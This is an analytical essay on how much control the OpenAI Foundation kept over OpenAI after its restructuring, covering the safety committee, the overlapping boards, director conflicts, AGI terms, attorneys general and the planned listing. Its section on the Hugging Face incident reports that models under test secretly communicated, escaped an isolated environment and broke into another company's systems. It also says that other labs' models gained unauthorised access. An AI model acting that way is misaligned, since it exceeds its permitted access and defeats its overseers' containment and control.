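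The question may soon be practical. Altman predicted in an August 2026 interview that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI running internally before 2027. If AGI is that near, a competitor could be close too. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the promise was still on OpenAI's website, but that OpenAI had given little indication of how it now regarded the promise.

### What the committee did in its first year

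The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback.

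This counts against the strongest version of The Midas Project's prediction. Delaying a model usually has some downside for OpenAI, and the group had named deployment timelines as something OpenAI might exclude. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so some of the delays may predate the new rule.

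As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no staff dedicated to helping the nonprofit oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can veto the company's releases.

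The California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could have demanded staff for the committee at any time, so their apparent absence looks like a choice by its directors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, overstates the agreement when it says the Foundation is required to staff the committee properly.

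### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Not For Private Gain recounts earlier warnings. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were communicating, but did not understand the significance. In late June, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

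Whether to keep testing models that are getting out of their test environment is a safety and security issue on any reasonable reading, so a narrow definition of safety cannot explain this failure. Not For Private Gain describes safety and security decisions as the narrow domain where the nonprofit kept full control. Yet nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. The mission-only rule binds directors, so it has little effect on decisions that staff make without them.

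The incident also took place inside the company before any release, whereas the agreements explicitly name halting a release as the committee's strongest power. The committee's authority over "model development" and its power to require safeguards probably cover internal testing too. But to use those powers, the committee would need to know what was happening in OpenAI's laboratories from week to week, which is hard for part-time directors without staff.

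None of this shows that OpenAI's directors put profit before the mission. Staff can misjudge a danger without thinking about money, and Not For Private Gain describes the company only as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so OpenAI's structure was probably not the main cause, although Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case the most serious. The incident is better evidence that the new safeguards missed a problem that had been developing for two months.

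OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the California attorney general's office is conducting its own. In August OpenAI announced that it was slowing "some of our most advanced training runs" to speed up work on safeguards. OpenAI thus changed both the pace of training and its use of computing power for safety reasons, which undercuts any later claim that such decisions are purely commercial.

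The state of OpenAI's internal safety teams is less clear. *OpenAI Report Card* states as fact that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, just before the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the claim comes from a Financial Times report and that OpenAI disputes it, saying the team still exists.

### OpenAI's other safety commitments

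In a separate dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI denied it. Under the law, a developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An outsider can check a release against a published framework much more easily than against the mission-only rule, which depends on what directors were thinking.

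In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It lacks the older framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of certain dangerous capabilities. It mostly concerns models released to the public, whereas the older framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. Under the new framework OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one provides for outside evaluations.

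Of the events in the first year, this episode came closest to what The Midas Project had predicted, although it involved a different rule. OpenAI kept its broader promises but limited its legal exposure under SB 53 to a narrower set. It had an ordinary reason to write a document for the new laws, and the Preparedness Framework remained in effect. Even so, this makes it more plausible that OpenAI would choose a narrow reading of "safety and security issues" if a broad one became expensive.

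OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework therefore did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, and it listed no safeguards for models with critical capabilities. By then, OpenAI had classified Astra, a model it was preparing to release, as having critical cyberattack capabilities. It had paused some of the work on Astra and promised to update the framework.

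OpenAI's first annual report on its progress toward the mission would be an obvious place to explain how the company reads the rule, but the report had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its update in September 2026. The group listed the scope of "safety and security" first among eight topics it wanted the report to cover, and said OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the relevant part of its contract with the nonprofit. The California agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could meet that requirement without defining "safety and security."

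## Whether the nonprofit still controls the company

The nonprofit no longer directs what the company does outside safety and security, but it chooses the company's directors. On matters such as pricing or lobbying, those directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and Ebrahim (2026) notes that they decide for themselves how much weight to give each. The nonprofit's influence over most of OpenAI's business therefore depends on its power to replace the directors and its willingness to do so against the company's wishes.

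### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also vote to remove them at any time. Microsoft's 27% stake did not come with a board seat.

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain warned that investors could use this power against directors who seemed too focused on the mission.

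When the deal closed, the other shareholders would have found it very hard to remove directors. According to NBC News Clone's *A nonprofit on top, billions below*, employees received 26% of the company, a group of investors including SoftBank 15%, and other investors 6%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares have to support it. Microsoft, SoftBank's group and most of the employees would all have had to agree. They could then have removed three of the nine directors on the present board, and the Foundation would have appointed three more.

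Johnston is partly right that a smaller stake means less control. With more than a third of the votes, the Foundation could have blocked any removal on its own. But its right to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares, so it would keep that right even if its ordinary stake shrank.

The restructuring agreements also protect the Class N shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of them, to create other stock that votes on directors, to sell or merge material assets, or to amend its charter in ways that harm the Foundation. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a reduction of its Class N rights, it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice, and they can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the proposal. They have no automatic veto, so they would have to go to court or persuade OpenAI to change or drop the proposal.

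Investors therefore cannot simply take away the nonprofit's powers. The bigger danger is that the Foundation's directors will leave those powers unused or agree to give them up.

### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also make up the company's entire board: Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The other two, Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, serve only on the nonprofit's board.

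Suppose the company's board approves a lobbying campaign against a law that would slow OpenAI down but probably benefit the public. The company's directors may consider the profits at stake, because the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. The Foundation's directors, who owe their duty to the mission, should then ask whether to replace the people who approved the campaign. But nine of the eleven Foundation directors would be voting on whether to replace themselves. If Kolter and Christiano wanted a change, they would need four of those nine to join them for a majority.

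Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, made this criticism when the deal closed. Not For Private Gain later wrote that if the directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" and would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers to defend against a takeover by Elon Musk.

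An advantage of sharing directors is that they know what the company is doing. The nonprofit's directors also oversaw the whole business before 2025, but then their only duty was to the mission. Now they must also consider shareholders' interests when they act for the company, and disregard those interests when they act for the nonprofit. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties, which seems a weak remedy for a conflict built into the structure.

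They also required OpenAI to name, by 28 October 2026, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In early September Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not done so. Later that month the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so OpenAI appears to have met the deadline.

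Christiano worked at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His appointment gives the nonprofit a director with relevant expertise and a publicly stated view that OpenAI must do more. It should help much more on the safety committee, where he is one of five members if the other four remain, than on the full board.

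### What the OpenAI Files found

The Midas Project made its main contribution to this part of the debate before the deal, in June 2025, when *The OpenAI Files* documented business interests that might influence the directors. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, used those findings to question the independence of Taylor, Ogunlesi and D'Angelo. Not For Private Gain updated the list in September 2026 and added the two newest directors.

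| Director | Business interest | Connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | Partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Its Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Sam Altman | Personal investments | Holds stakes in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
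| David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank | OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | OpenAI customer |

Of these connections, Ogunlesi's is probably the most troubling for the mission, because a data-centre fund gains when AI companies expand quickly, whether or not that benefits humanity. Taylor and D'Angelo run companies that depend on OpenAI's models, so they might favour cheap and early access to new ones. D'Angelo also sits on the safety committee, which can delay those models. By contrast, a large bank's use of ChatGPT gives its chief executive little personal reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of OpenAI's mission.

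None of this proves that a director acted improperly. When Taylor launched Sierra in February 2024, he promised in an interview with Fortune (2024) to recuse himself whenever the two companies' interests might overlap. But according to a summary by Filonov of the news site Oninvest, *The OpenAI Files* noted that OpenAI had announced no recusals from its decisions on the restructuring, including the removal of the profit caps. Mowshowitz reports that the board's vote was unanimous, but that does not rule out abstentions. OpenAI could easily have answered this criticism by publishing who took part.

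*The OpenAI Files* also criticised Altman for playing down his financial interest in OpenAI when much of his fortune was in companies that benefit from its growth. In a May 2026 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked him for OpenAI's policies on preventing conflicts of interest, citing reports that the directors who dismissed him in 2023 knew little about his personal investments.

### Who decides that a director is independent

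The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's own board, including any directors with outside interests, decides whether a director meets the second condition.

OpenAI described every director except Altman as independent before the 2026 appointments. In October 2025, Lovely argued that Altman, Taylor, Ogunlesi and D'Angelo plausibly failed the test, which would leave only four of the company's eight directors independent, short of a majority. Larry Summers, one of the other four, has since left the board. Of the present nine directors, eight are independent if only Altman fails the test, and three if all six directors in the table fail.

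The strict count probably goes too far, for the reason given earlier about the banks. But OpenAI would still lose its independent majority if four of the other five directors in the table failed the test. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this condition, but accepts that OpenAI complies if independence only means not working for the company. OpenAI has not disclosed the standard its board applies or the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. It also has not confirmed who sits on the three board committees that the agreements reserve for independent directors.

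### Who governs AGI

The nonprofit has lost the authority over AGI that the 2019 arrangement reserved for it. It keeps only its power over safety decisions and over who sits on the company's board.

Microsoft's new terms help explain the difference. Previously, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, as NBC News Clone describes it, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then. It may use OpenAI's research methods through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first.

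The panel does solve one problem, since OpenAI had a commercial reason to declare AGI early and cut Microsoft off, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, but that concession gave the company more freedom and did not restore the nonprofit's authority over AGI.

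The safety committee could still halt the release of an AGI system it considered dangerous. It would have a much weaker basis for stopping a safe system on the grounds that selling it would concentrate wealth or power in too few hands. The old arrangement let the nonprofit make that judgment, which is central to a mission to benefit all of humanity. The Midas Project had helped ask OpenAI about this in the August 2025 letter. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a poignant loss", though it recognised that investors in a public offering would have struggled to accept the old terms.

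### What the attorneys general can enforce

Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, thought the deal was better than he had expected. Obsolete reports that he argued the overlap between the boards matters less because the nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty. In the lobbying example, they could take the Foundation's directors to court for keeping company directors who repeatedly undermined the mission.

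That power is real, but it would be hard to use on matters other than safety. The company's directors may balance profit against the mission, so a decision that favours profit is not necessarily a breach. An attorney general would have to show that the Foundation's directors were disloyal, not just too lenient, in tolerating such a decision.

The attorneys general can also apply pressure without suing. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT, saying that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this. OpenAI announced changes for users in mental health crises the day before the restructuring closed. At that point it still needed the attorneys general not to oppose the deal, and they no longer have that leverage. But they do have regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and specific conditions to enforce, and Not For Private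 Gain thinks these could make their oversight more active than before.

The attorneys general's role became more important after *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The new structure survived, but the verdict concerned only timing and did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Even if Johnston is right that OpenAI owes the public a duty, members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's mission and mostly have to rely on the attorneys general.

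### How much control is left

Taylor claimed that the restructuring preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". As a comparison with other AI companies, this is plausible, since few companies have a charity that appoints their whole board and can halt their products. The Midas Project was comparing OpenAI with its own earlier structure, so both could be right.

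Tyler Whitmer and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain made a similar comparison in November 2025, calling the nonprofit's remaining control "a significant downgrade" from the 2019 structure but a meaningful improvement on the December 2024 plan.

The nonprofit's earlier control was less effective than a comparison with 2019 can suggest. In November 2023, its board used its full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but he returned after what Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, describes as a chaotic week that included a mass employee revolt. The restructuring took away legal rights that the nonprofit had already struggled to use.

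Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The group predicted that the Foundation would behave like a corporate foundation, doing some good work while serving the company's interests. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* (2026) found similar worries about the Foundation's independence among other nonprofit leaders.

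Weissman's word is too strong for safety decisions, because Kolter testified that his committee twice formally requested delays. It fits the rest of the business better, where the Foundation is not publicly known to have overruled the company. The power to dismiss directors can affect how they act even if nobody uses it, because they may fear losing their seats. But that effect must be small when most of the people who could dismiss the directors are the directors themselves.

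In June 2025, The Midas Project warned more cautiously in *The OpenAI Files* that the nonprofit's board might no longer have "all the authority it would need" to hold OpenAI to its mission. That has turned out to be accurate for decisions outside safety.

### The planned public offering

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, but said it had not decided on the timing. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their financial experience with the planned listing. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

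A listing would not by itself cancel the Class N rights. To weaken them, OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval, and the attorneys general would get 21 days' notice. But investors may well ask for changes, and nine of the eleven people deciding for the Foundation would also be directors of the company trying to sell its shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers over directors and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

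The Foundation's ordinary stake will probably keep shrinking. Not For Private Gain calculates that it may already have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. At that level, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 86% of the other shares, down from 90%. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, but hasn't said whose shares it would use. If OpenAI's 5% came entirely from the Foundation, the required portion of the other shares would drop to about 81%. Shareholders would still find it hard to remove a director, so dilution threatens the Foundation's control much less than a change to the Class N rights would.

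A public offering could also make conflicts of interest easier to check. US securities rules require companies to disclose significant transactions in which their directors have a material interest. Some of the dealings that The Midas Project pieced together from public sources could then appear in OpenAI's own filings.
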